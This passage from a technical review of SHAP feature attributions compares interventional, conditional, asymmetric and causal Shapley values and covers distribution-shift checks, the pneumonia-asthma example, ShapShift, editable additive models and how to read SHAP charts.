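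The substitution caused the failures. If the software takes a case whose readings are all near 0 and replaces half of them with readings near 1, it creates an outlier, and the detector flags it. Conditional SHAP had a far lower error rate, but Frye and colleagues had generated the data themselves, so they could draw missing values from the true distribution, which practitioners cannot do.

An interventional explanation depends on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs, so anyone who controls that behaviour can deliberately make the explanation misleading.

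### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

Conditional SHAP avoids impossible applicants, but it gives 0.8 to a feature that the model does not use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider this a conceptual mistake. They distinguish a feature of the world from the number that enters the program. People with higher incomes usually have more savings, but overwriting the income field in the program leaves the savings field unchanged. An explanation of the program concerns the effect of changing its inputs. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which distinguishes setting a variable from observing it, the interventional formula gives that effect. The argument holds whatever the causal relations among the features in the world.

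Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional formula and used the interventional one as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argued that the interventional formula was the right one, and that attempts to get closer to the conditional formula were making SHAP worse.

Aas and colleagues pointed out that features in real data are rarely independent. They thought KernelSHAP's answers could be very wrong when features are strongly correlated, even for a simple linear model. In a simulation with ten skewed features, KernelSHAP had a mean absolute error of 1.182, while the best of their alternatives had an error of 0.199. That method fills in missing features from similar training cases when at most three features are known, and from a fitted normal distribution otherwise.

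Janzing and colleagues also ran simulations and found the interventional version more accurate. Neither set of results can settle the dispute, because each group measured error against its own target. Aas and colleagues took the exact conditional values as the truth, so the answer of 2 and 0 is wrong by their standard. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took the truth to be each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Interventional SHAP computes this same quantity for a linear model, so by their standard the answer of 1.2 and 0.8 is wrong.

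Path-dependent TreeSHAP is not a computational shortcut to conditional values, although some papers class it as conditional. In the ten-feature simulation, its error was 1.181, practically the same as KernelSHAP's. A tree that reproduces *f* = *x*₁ never splits on *x*₂, so TreeSHAP gives *x*₂ a value of zero.

Sundararajan and Najmi explain how an unused feature can receive credit without breaking the dummy axiom. The axiom covers only features that add nothing to any coalition, and *x*₂ adds 1.6 when it comes first. Shapley's theorem therefore still holds for the coalition values, but it no longer guarantees that an unused feature gets zero, although most readers would expect it to. An auditor who sees credit for a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer the single-baseline value function, which always gives unused features zero.

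Sundararajan and Najmi also showed how much conditional SHAP depends on the estimate of the data distribution. The simplest estimate averages the model's predictions over training cases that match the known feature values exactly. With continuous features, the only match may be the case itself. The first feature added then identifies the case and is credited with the whole difference between its prediction and the average prediction. SHAP averages over all orders of adding features, and each feature comes first equally often, so all of them get the same SHAP value. Sundararajan and Najmi tested a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features received identical attributions. Counting near matches as matches avoids this problem, but different definitions of "near" gave different attributions,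 and they found no clear way to choose among them.

Attributions also depend on which features are included. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* shows that adding an exact copy of a feature changes the conditional values of all the features involved. Suppose the worked example gains a third feature, *x*₃, which always equals *x*₂ and which the model also ignores. Knowing one or both copies is worth 1.6. At least one copy now comes before *x*₁ in two thirds of the orders, up from half when there was only *x*₂. The copies get 0.53 each, or 1.07 together, and *x*₁ falls from 1.2 to 0.93. Together, the two ignored features now get more credit than the only feature the model uses, even though the model's predictions are the same.

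### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right way to fill in missing features depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know why a bank's model refused a loan needs an explanation that is true to the model, which favours interventional SHAP. A biologist who trains a model to find out which genes matter needs one that is true to the data, and cares little about that particular model because many others would fit equally well.

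For the loan case, they trained a logistic regression on Lending Club data and ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value. They then set up to ten features to their averages, in order of rank, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The interventional ranking led to a much larger fall. This result was nearly inevitable, because the log odds in a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the features, and a feature's interventional value is exactly how much the log odds fall when it is set to its average. The experiment illustrates the argument well but adds little independent support for it.

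In their gene experiment, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then fitted a lasso regression, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional SHAP, because conditional SHAP gives some credit to dropped genes that are correlated with the selected ones.

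Interventional SHAP also found more of the right genes when the lasso was replaced with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. This gave much the same benefit as conditional SHAP, and fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the estimates for conditional SHAP took six hours on a laptop. Changing the model may be the better remedy for a researcher who is free to choose it, but a lender who must explain a score that the model has already produced can't do this.

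*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* calls the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP a catch-22. Interventional SHAP lets the model's irrelevant behaviour on unrealistic inputs affect the explanation, while conditional SHAP needs a second model of how the features relate, which can introduce its own errors. The paper also argues that both forms are a poor match for what people expect of an explanation, and advises against Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Chen and colleagues think a stated purpose provides that interpretation.

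Their view seems better for someone with a definite question. For a refusal letter about the model in the worked example, 2 and 0 is the only defensible answer, because changing *x*₂ could never change the score. For a study of which measurements carry information about the prediction, 0 for *x*₂ would be misleading. But a method that suits the purpose still has its weaknesses. A lender who rightly chooses interventional SHAP is still using a calculation that includes the 20-year-old with 30 years of work.

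### Grouping correlated features

The simplest remedy is to report one number for a group of correlated features. In the worked example, *x*₁ and *x*₂ together get 2 under both interventional SHAP (2 + 0) and conditional SHAP (1.2 + 0.8). The group's total is still 2 with the extra copy. In the employment example, age and years of work together get −20 whatever the model returns for the impossible applicant.

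Aas and colleagues group features using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that compares how often two features put a pair of cases in the same order with how often they put them in opposite orders. The distance between two features is 1 − |τ|, so features with a strong negative correlation also count as close. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merges the closest groups, measuring the distance between two groups by their least similar pair of features, one from each group. They recommend forming the groups once for the whole dataset, because explanations would be hard to compare if the groups changed from person to person.

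Some analysts compute a SHAP value for every feature and then add up the values within each group of correlated features. This shortens the chart and can reveal that a group matters even when none of its features ranks in the top ten. But if the SHAP values are interventional, the calculation still includes unrealistic mixtures of the applicant's values and a reference case's values. An analyst can avoid mixtures within a group by treating the group as a single player in the Shapley calculation, so that the software takes all of the group's values from the applicant or all of them from the same reference case.

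Correlations between groups remain and can be serious. Aas and colleagues applied their method to a model of mortgage default with 28 features, all derived from customers' bank transactions, which they sorted into twelve groups. For one customer, their conditional estimate found that one group raised the predicted risk the most, while KernelSHAP found that the same group lowered it the most.

Grouping also loses detail. An applicant cannot tell from a group total of 2 which of the features the model uses, and a total near zero may be the sum of two large effects that cancel. Grouping works best when the features have a natural common name, such as "recent account balances", and when nobody needs to act on one of them separately.

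### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Another remedy is to use knowledge of which features influence which. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) can do this by averaging only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects, rather than over all orders. If *x*₂ is the season and *x*₁ the temperature, the season must come first. In the worked example, the season then gets 1.6 and the temperature gets the remaining 0.4. The method gives up the symmetry axiom and keeps the others.

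Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the value function to

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

where *do* means setting the features in the world, not just observing them or overwriting an input. Setting the season changes the temperature. Setting the temperature, say by heating a room, does not change the season. Interventional SHAP leaves out such knock-on effects by design, as it concerns only the program's inputs.

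The results for the worked example depend on why the two features are correlated. Each cell gives the value of *x*₁, then the value of *x*₂.

| Source of the correlation | Interventional | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₂ influences *x*₁ | 2, 0 | 1.2, 0.8 | 0.4, 1.6 | 1.2, 0.8 |
| *x*₁ influences *x*₂ | 2, 0 | 1.2, 0.8 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Something else influences both | 2, 0 | 1.2, 0.8 | 1.2, 0.8 | 2, 0 |
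| Each influences the other | 2, 0 | 1.2, 0.8 | 1.2, 0.8 | 1.2, 0.8 |

Causal Shapley values give *x*₂ credit only where changing it would change *x*₁. Heskes and colleagues also split each value into a direct effect through the model and an indirect effect through other features. All of *x*₂'s credit in the table is indirect.

The main example from Heskes and colleagues is a model of bicycle rentals in Washington. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Interventional SHAP explained both predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature, although 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season, and causal values divided it between season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues find the causal values the most natural and cite psychological research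 on how people judge causes in support. They also note that in other studies people blamed the root cause in a chain of events, which favours the asymmetric values. They left the question of which explanations practitioners need to later user studies.

Asymmetric values are also fragile. Take a model that returns 1 if exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is "yes", with all combinations equally common. Its average output is 0.5, and the expected output is still 0.5 once one input is known. When the output is 1, the input that comes second therefore gets the remaining 0.5. Averaging over both orders gives each input 0.25. If the analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, the values become 0 and 0.5, even if the first has no causal effect on the second.

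*shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, implements both methods. The user supplies a causal ordering, which may be partial, and puts features whose order is unknown into the same group. For causal values, the user must also state whether a hidden common cause accounts for the correlations within each group.

The analyst cannot check these statements against the data, since all four rows of the table describe features with the same means, variances and correlation. The analyst has to know from elsewhere that seasons affect temperatures. That is easy with seasons, but a lender may not know whether low savings lead to missed payments or the reverse. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* describes this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a significant limitation. The analyst does at least have to write the assumption down, so a critic can see it and dispute it. An analyst who can't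 defend one ordering could compute the values under each plausible ordering and report how much they differ.

### Estimation with tabular foundation models

Conditional and causal values both require an estimate of the missing features given the known ones. One approach is to model the distribution of the features and draw samples from it, as Aas and colleagues do. Another is to use regression to fit a second model that predicts the first model's output from the known features alone. In the worked example, regressing the predictions on *x*₂ gives a line with a slope of 0.8 and a value of 1.6 at *x*₂ = 2. Each coalition needs its own regression, so a model with fourteen features needs more than 16,000 regressions.

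Olsen and Christensen tested whether TabPFN could do this work. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. Given a table of known cases, it makes predictions for new ones without further training, so software can reuse the same network for every coalition.

They compared TabPFN with established methods on five real datasets. They measured the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the estimated coalition value, because the true conditional SHAP values are unknown for real data. A lower score is better, but even a perfect method would not reach zero, because the missing features carry information that the known ones lack. The scores are comparable only within a row.

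| Dataset | Features | Assuming independence | Best established method | Best TabPFN version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous features | 7 | 8.679 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
| Abalone, all features | 8 | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Adult (income) | 14 | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

TabPFN performed best on three datasets, by margins of about 3% or less. Olsen and Christensen describe it as "only marginally worse" elsewhere, which is fair for Adult but not for Wine, where its error was 82% higher than that of separately trained random forests. For both datasets, the model being explained was a tree ensemble, whose output changes in steps. Regression methods built from trees follow these steps better than TabPFN does.

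How much time TabPFN saves depends heavily on which method it is compared with. On the full Abalone data, TabPFN took about 4 minutes, while the most accurate established method, a generative neural network, took nearly 12 hours. But a simpler regression took three and a half minutes and scored 1.185. On the diabetes data, where the model to explain was linear, ordinary linear regression scored 0.126 in two seconds, and the best TabPFN versions took more than 12 minutes to score 0.125. TabPFN also ran on a graphics processor and the other methods on ordinary processors, so the times are not strictly comparable.

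By default, TabPFN averages eight runs with slightly altered inputs. Explaining 162 people in the Adult data this way took about three days, compared with 35 days for the slower tree-based regression. A single run took about 11 hours and was almost as accurate. Olsen and Christensen also tried using one table for all the coalitions instead of a separate table for each. When they marked the unknown features as missing, the errors on Abalone were four to seven times those of the separate approach, probably because TabPFN's training had included few tables with whole columns missing.

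For a smooth model with about ten features, an analyst can start with ordinary regression and switch to TabPFN if its error is clearly lower. For a tree ensemble, tree-based regression is the safer first choice. With thirty features, an analyst would have to sample the coalitions whichever of these methods they used.

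## Checking whether the model's patterns hold outside its training data

If a model has learned a pattern that does not hold for the people it scores today, neither the reference data nor the value function can correct it. The best-known example comes from a 1990s hospital project.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The researchers also tried a method that produces readable rules, and one of its rules was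 that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit could have sent these patients home.

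Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, 20% would die if sent home, and the average risk over all patients is 11%. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts a 5% risk of death for an asthmatic patient. If nothing else about the patient affects the prediction, SHAP attributes −6 percentage points to asthma. The attribution describes the model correctly, but the prediction is correct only for a patient who goes to intensive care and is 15 percentage points too low for one who is sent home.

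SHAP could not have revealed the reason, because the 46 features in one of the project's datasets covered medical history, examination, laboratory results and X-rays, but not the treatment that followed. A test on held-out patients would not have revealed it either. Those patients had received the same care, so a model that had learned the pattern scored better on them.

Whether the pattern is an error depends on what the model is used for. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) said a similar pneumonia model was good for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it to make treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care.

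### Reading SHAP values as facts about the world

Google Cloud warns users of its explanation service that attributions "can only reveal the patterns the model found in the data". The strength of a feature's attribution does not prove whether the feature is related to the outcome. Google adds that attributions alone cannot show whether a model is fair or of sound quality.

Researchers often treat SHAP and LIME explanations as evidence about the world, not just about the model. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME, mostly in business research, and found that 42.5% did this, for example by moving from "the model predicts that these customers will leave" to "these customers are more likely to leave". In leading journals the share was 16.1%.

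To find out how often this step is safe, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, with outcomes generated by a known formula *G*. They used three levels each for the number of features, the correlation between features, the number of nonlinear terms and the number of interactions. For each dataset, they searched several families of models for the most accurate model and explained that one.

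They then scored the explanations in two ways. Direction alignment is the share of tests in which the SHAP value of a feature and the true outcome move the same way when the feature changes by an amount δ:

$$\operatorname{sign}\bigl[\phi_j(x^{+\delta})-\phi_j(x)\bigr]=\operatorname{sign}\bigl[G(x^{+\delta})-G(x)\bigr]$$

Here *x* with the superscript +δ is the same case with δ added to feature *j*. When the true change is negligible, the SHAP value should also barely change. Strength alignment is the rank correlation between the features' importance in the model and in *G*, both measured by the average size of their SHAP values. It is 1 when the rankings match. With five features, it falls to 0.5 if the explanation swaps the first feature with the third and the fourth with the fifth.

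On average, both scores were high, and SHAP did better than LIME. But some datasets scored much lower, and SHAP's strength alignment fell to about 0.5 in the worst cases. A researcher with a single real dataset has no known formula to compare with, so they cannot tell from the chart whether their dataset is one of the bad cases.

SHAP's direction alignment rose by about 0.10 with each gain of 5 percentage points in a model's test accuracy. Among the properties of the data, correlation between features reduced alignment the most, because a model can use one correlated feature in place of another and predict just as well. Nonlinear terms and interactions also reduced alignment, but by less.

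Even high accuracy was not enough, since similarly accurate models can rely on different features. Wang and colleagues took the ten best models for each dataset, with accuracies within 3 percentage points of one another. In one 20-feature dataset, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Averaging the SHAP values of the ten models improved the directions somewhat but did not remove the worst failures.

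Disagreement between good models' feature rankings can serve as a warning. Across the datasets, agreement between these rankings had a correlation of 0.79 with SHAP's strength alignment, but only 0.33 with its direction alignment. Agreement between the models' predictions had almost no correlation with strength alignment (0.09). An analyst who wants to interpret a ranking should therefore train several good models and compare their SHAP rankings, not just their outputs.

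This check would not have caught the asthma pattern. The rule learner and the logistic regression had both found it, and the hospital researchers assumed that the neural networks had too. Different models learn the same pattern when the data strongly support it, as they did here. In the simulations, the formula that generated the training data also defined the correct answer, so a pattern produced by hospital policy would have counted as correct. The results show that SHAP can misrepresent even the data a model was trained on.

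Wang and colleagues recommend using SHAP to suggest hypotheses and then testing them with other methods. They cite a study of restaurant survival that used SHAP to find candidate features and then estimated their effects with causal forests, a method designed for causal questions.

### Two kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift can take two forms. In a covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the relation between features and outcome stays the same, as when a lender starts to receive applications from younger people. The model may then have to make predictions about kinds of cases for which it had little training data. In a concept shift, the relation itself changes, as when people with stable jobs begin to default because their industry is in trouble. The model can then be wrong even about familiar cases.

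In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues used simulations to examine how both kinds affect LIME. They generated 20,000 cases from two groups and measured how often LIME's simple linear model gave the same prediction as the model it was explaining. They then compared this rate of agreement between the groups.

For the covariate shift, they removed part of one group's range of values from the training data, so the training range covered less of the test range. For the concept shift, they made the relation between a feature and the outcome differ between the groups. The table gives the gap for neural networks in percentage points.

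| Change in the simulation | Network that knew the group | Network that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with test range falls from 100% to 20% | 0.18 to 4.46 | 0.18 to 0.84 |
| Concept shift rises from moderate to high | 1.47 to 5.92 | 3.70 to 27.63 |

The worst result came from a network that was not given the group as an input, even though the relation depended on it. For logistic regression, the gap stayed below 0.6 points under moderate and high concept shift, even though the model's accuracy became more unequal between the groups. LIME can easily approximate a linear model, so its explanations stayed faithful to the model even as it became less accurate for one group.

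Results on real data were less consistent. Mhasawade and colleagues removed men who worked long hours from the training data in the Adult income dataset. The gap between men and women widened from 2.94 to 4.61 points for the network that was not given a person's sex, but narrowed from 2.93 to 0.50 for the one that was. These numbers also do not apply to SHAP, whose values add up exactly even when a shift has made the model's output wrong.

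### Four checks

The analyst should check whether the training data contained cases like the new one. Comparing each value with the lowest and highest in the training data is quick but can miss large gaps. In the pneumonia data, recorded heart rates ran from about 10 to 200, but none lay between 40 and 120, which includes the whole normal range for adults. For 91% of patients the rate was 0, a code meaning that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. If a hospital began to record every heart rate, a normal rate of 75 would fall where the model had no training data, but SHAP would still give it an attribution. A histogram of each feature shows such gaps. The analyst should also look for training cases that resemble the new one on several features at once, because values that are common individually may rarely occur together.

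The next check compares the direction of each effect with what specialists know. To find that direction, the analyst has to plot a feature's SHAP values against the feature itself over many cases, because the sign of a single SHAP value depends on the reference group. Specialists should ideally write down the directions they expect before they see the plot, since people can think of a reason for almost any pattern afterwards.

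In the pneumonia data, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. Other surprising patterns may be real. Among patients with cancer, the predicted risk was highest for the youngest adults, probably because some of them had childhood cancers that doctors had not cured. Unexpected patterns are a reason to investigate, but deleting them all would remove true patterns along with false ones.

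The next check is to test the model on data from another place or period. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 from 2013. This shows whether patterns hold from one year to the next, but it can expose a pattern like the asthma one only if whatever produced the pattern is different in the new data. Asthma would still have looked safe in a later year's data from the same hospitals, as long as they kept sending asthmatics to intensive care. Data from hospitals with a different policy would have been more useful, but nobody could ethically create such data by withholding care.

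Finally, the analyst can track attributions once the model is in use. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 method that compares the distributions of SHAP values in two datasets to detect shifts that affect the model and trace them to particular features. The reference data should stay the same from month to month, or the SHAP values will change even if the applicants do not.

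Tracking SHAP values can miss a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, because interventional SHAP values depend only on the inputs when the model and reference data are fixed. If the hospitals stopped sending asthmatics to intensive care, more of these patients would die, but their records on arrival and their SHAP values would look the same as before. A monitoring system therefore has to record outcomes as well, and a lender may have to wait years for them.

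### Explaining a change in the average prediction

Monitoring often begins with a change in an aggregate figure, such as a fall in a lender's average score. ShapShift, a method by Bewley and colleagues, attributes shares of such a change to different shifts in the population. It applies the Shapley formula to proportions of people instead of features.

In this example, the loan model is a tree that splits on job stability and then on debt. Last year 60% of applicants had a stable job, and 75% of those had low debt. This year 40% have a stable job, and 50% of those have low debt. Among applicants without a stable job, half had low debt in both years. The model's average score fell from 67.5 to 57.

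ShapShift first lists the proportion at each split of the tree. It then calculates the average score for every mixture of last year's and this year's proportions.

| Proportions taken from this year | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.5 |
| Stable job | 60 |
| Low debt among those with a stable job | 63 |
| Both | 57 |

If the job proportion changes first, it lowers the average by 7.5, and the debt proportion then lowers it by another 3. If the debt proportion changes first, it lowers the average by 4.5, and the job proportion then lowers it by another 6. Averaged over the two orders, the smaller share of people with stable jobs accounts for −6.75 and the higher debts among them for −3.75, which add up to the fall of 10.5. The proportion that did not change gets zero.

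The method uses proportions within a subgroup, such as the share of people with stable jobs who have low debt, because each can change while the others stay fixed. If it used shares of the whole population, raising one would mean lowering others, and the result would depend on which ones the analyst chose to lower.

For an ensemble, ShapShift analyses one tree at a time. The tree sorts people into leaves, and ShapShift calculates the whole ensemble's average prediction in each leaf before and after the shift. These averages may have changed because of differences the tree does not capture. ShapShift therefore includes them as one extra player in the Shapley calculation, and that player's Shapley value is the unexplained part of the overall change. It repeats this for every tree and keeps the tree with the smallest unexplained part.

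In a forest of 100 trees for diagnosing breast cancer, the average predicted probability of malignancy fell by 25 percentage points between early and later cases. The unexplained part of this fall ranged from 31.2% for the worst tree to 0.4% for the best. Based on the best tree, nearly all of the fall came from a larger share of cases with low scores for normal nucleoli, a measurement of the cell nucleus.

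Other models, such as neural networks, need a surrogate tree. ShapShift grows one whose leaf averages change as little as possible between the two populations, whereas an ordinary surrogate imitates the model's predictions. For a neural network that predicts diabetes, ShapShift's tree reduced the unexplained part from 73% to 8.1%.

Bewley and colleagues tested the method on 250 shifts between US states and years in census data. The unexplained part averaged less than 6% for every type of model, though it was occasionally much larger. They also reweighted the data to change one proportion at a time, and the effects on the average prediction closely matched the Shapley values. However, they trained each model on data from both sides of the shift, so the experiment did not reproduce the usual situation, in which a model trained on one population is applied to a new one.

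A small unexplained part means only that ShapShift has accounted for the change in predictions. The predictions may still be wrong, and ShapShift does not check them against outcomes. It also does not explain why a proportion changed. More low scores for normal nucleoli could reflect a difference in the patients or a change in who gets tested, and a doctor would respond differently to each. With a surrogate model, ShapShift can attribute a change in predictions to a feature that the original model does not use but that is correlated with one it does.

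### Editing an additive model

When a check reveals a bad pattern, someone has to change the model. SHAP offers no way to do this, since changing a number in the explanation doesn't change the prediction. Removing the asthma feature and retraining may not work either, because the model could use wheezing or chronic lung disease as a proxy for asthma.

Caruana and colleagues instead recommend generalised additive models, which experts can read and edit directly. Such a model has the form

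$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

where *p* is the probability of death. Each *f* with one subscript is a curve for one feature, and those with two subscripts are a limited number of interactions, which the software draws as heat maps. If there are no interactions, the height of a curve at a patient's value is exactly the interventional SHAP value on this scale, with the training data as reference. But the curve is also part of the model, so an expert who redraws it changes the predictions.

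On data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, asthma again lowered the additive model's predicted risk. An expert could delete the asthma term or make it positive without retraining the model. Making the model editable did not reduce its accuracy on the two datasets tested.

| Model | AUC for pneumonia deaths | AUC for 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
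| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model with interactions | 0.858 | 0.783 |

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool that lets experts edit a model's curves on screen. A physician on the team used it on a model that predicted whether children needed treatment for sepsis, trained on data from 26,564 patients. The model assigned a higher risk to a body temperature of 96°F than to 95°F. There is no physiological reason for this, so the physician smoothed out the peak. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors delayed treatment to see whether fever medicine worked. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk.

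GAM Changer recalculates the model's accuracy after every edit, for all patients or for a subgroup, and shows which other features the affected patients share. It keeps a history of the edits, lets users undo them, and requires them to confirm each edit before saving. Seven data scientists from finance, healthcare and media found the tool easy to use and suited to their work. Their feedback does not show that the edited models led to better care.

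Measured accuracy is also a poor guide to whether an edit was right. Correcting the asthma term would probably lower the AUC on the hospital's own test patients, because the asthmatics among them did survive more often. If nearly all the asthmatics in the data went to intensive care, the corrected risk can't be calculated from the data, so an expert who is confident that it should be higher still has to estimate by how much. Reviewing every curve is feasible for the pneumonia model's 56 terms, but hardly for the readmission model's 4,456.

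### Whether SHAP exposes bad patterns

SHAP values can expose a bad pattern, but only to a reader who already knows that the pattern is wrong. A chart in which asthma lowered the risk of death would have alarmed any doctor, much as the word "Posting" exposed the flaw in the newsgroup classifier. That is a good reason to look at SHAP values before using a model.

The pneumonia project shows how much experts can miss. Its researchers noticed the misleading pattern for asthma but not those for chest pain or chronic lung disease, which Caruana and colleagues identified some twenty years later in data from the same project. The original researchers could have corrected the neural networks for asthma in several ways, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have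 received more intensive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk.

SHAP would have made the networks easier to inspect, but a wrong pattern can still look plausible. Suppose heart failure triples the risk of death in untreated pneumonia patients, and intensive treatment reduces this to a 20% increase. A model trained on treated patients learns the 20% increase, and SHAP shows heart failure raising the risk, as every doctor expects. Nobody has reason to object, although the model greatly understates the danger of sending such a patient home.

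An explanation of a single case may not show the problem. If one patient in ten has asthma and asthma lowers the model's score by 0.5, an asthmatic patient gets a SHAP value of −0.45 for asthma and everyone else gets +0.05. Someone who reviews a few patients without asthma will see a tiny contribution from it and move on.

Analysts can look for such patterns before a surprising result appears. For each important feature, they can ask whether anyone acted on it before the outcome was known. Doctors, for example, treat patients differently because of asthma, chest pain or pregnancy. Similarly, a lender may have approved people with high debts only after a manager had looked at their savings. Its records would then make high debt look safer than it is, and a model trained on them would underestimate the risk for an applicant with high debts whose savings nobody had checked.

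## Reading a SHAP chart correctly

Even a correct explanation of a sound model can mislead someone who misreads it. People usually see SHAP values on a chart. The SHAP package has two standard charts, the waterfall for a single prediction and the beeswarm for many predictions.

### The waterfall chart

Suppose a lender's model predicts whether an applicant will default. The table lists the rows of a waterfall chart for one applicant, from top to bottom.

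| Row | Bar | Total after this bar | Total as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two missed payments | +1.50, red | −0.40 | 40% |
| Debts of 45% of income | +0.80, red | −1.90 | 13% |
| Account open for nine years | −0.60, blue | −2.70 | 6% |
| Seven other features | +0.10, red | −2.10 | 11% |
| Base value | none | −2.20 | 10% |

According to the package's documentation, a SHAP *waterfall plot* starts at the bottom with the base value, which is the model's average output over the reference data. Each red bar raises the total and each blue bar lowers it, until the top bar ends at the prediction, here −0.40.

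Red means only that a feature raised the output. In this example the output is a risk of default, so a red feature counts against the applicant. Red is favorable in the documentation's example, where the output is a person's chance of earning more than $50,000.

SHAP sorts the bars by size and groups the smallest in one row at the bottom. The running totals depend on this order, so −1.90 is not the model's output for any particular applicant. The grouped row can also hide effects that cancel. Its +0.10 could be the sum of +0.50 for one feature and −0.40 for another.

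### Log-odds

These bars are in log-odds, the package's default unit for classifiers built with XGBoost, a widely used program for training tree ensembles. The log-odds of a probability *p* are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by about 2.7. This raises the probability from 10% to 23%, from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. A bar of +1 can therefore represent an increase of 13, 23 or 6 percentage points, depending on the starting probability.

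Even within one chart, the number of percentage points a bar adds depends on its place in the order. In the table, the missed payments raise the prediction from 13% to 40%, or 27 points. If that bar came straight after the base value, it would raise the prediction from 10% to 33%, or 23 points. A safe summary is that the prediction rose from 10% to 40% and the missed payments contributed most to the difference.

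The 10% is also easy to misread, because it comes from the average log-odds, which is not the same as the average risk. If half the reference cases have a risk of 1% and the other half 50%, their average risk is 25.5%, but their average log-odds correspond to a risk of about 9%.

An analyst who wants to show probabilities can relabel the axis with a setting in SHAP's force plot, which draws the bars end to end on a single line. Or they can compute SHAP values for the probability itself. The bars are then in percentage points, but this is a new explanation with its own interactions. Suppose two features each add 2 to log-odds of −2.2 and do not interact on that scale. In probabilities, whichever feature comes first adds 35 points and the other adds 41, so SHAP gives each the average, 38.

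### The beeswarm chart

A beeswarm chart has a row for each feature, and each row has a dot for every case. According to SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, a dot's horizontal position is the feature's SHAP value for that case, and its colour is the feature's own value, from blue for low to red for high. In the documentation's income example, the dots for young people are blue and lie to the left, because the model predicts that young people are less likely to earn more than 50,000 dollars.

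Red and blue mean different things on waterfall and beeswarm charts. Blue on a waterfall chart means that a feature lowered the output, but on a beeswarm chart it means that the feature's value is low, so a blue dot on the right shows that a low value raised the output. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, object to this double use of one colour scale. They recommend plotting each feature's SHAP values against the feature, or removing the colour.

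Colour is even less help when numbers stand for categories. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* (Antoniadi, Galvin and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. One feature is the employment status of the patient's carer, stored as a code from 1 for paid work to 8 for "other". On a beeswarm chart, the dot for a retired carer (6) would be redder than the dot for one looking after the home (5), although the order of the codes means nothing.

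The chart ranks features by the average size of their SHAP values, ignoring the sign, and shows only the top ten unless the analyst changes the limit. This favours features with a modest effect on everyone. In the earlier example, where one patient in ten had asthma, the SHAP values for asthma were −0.45 and +0.05. Their average size across all patients is 0.09, so a feature that moves every prediction by 0.10 would rank higher. The documentation suggests sorting by the largest single effect to find features with a large effect on a few people.

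### A bar is not a slope

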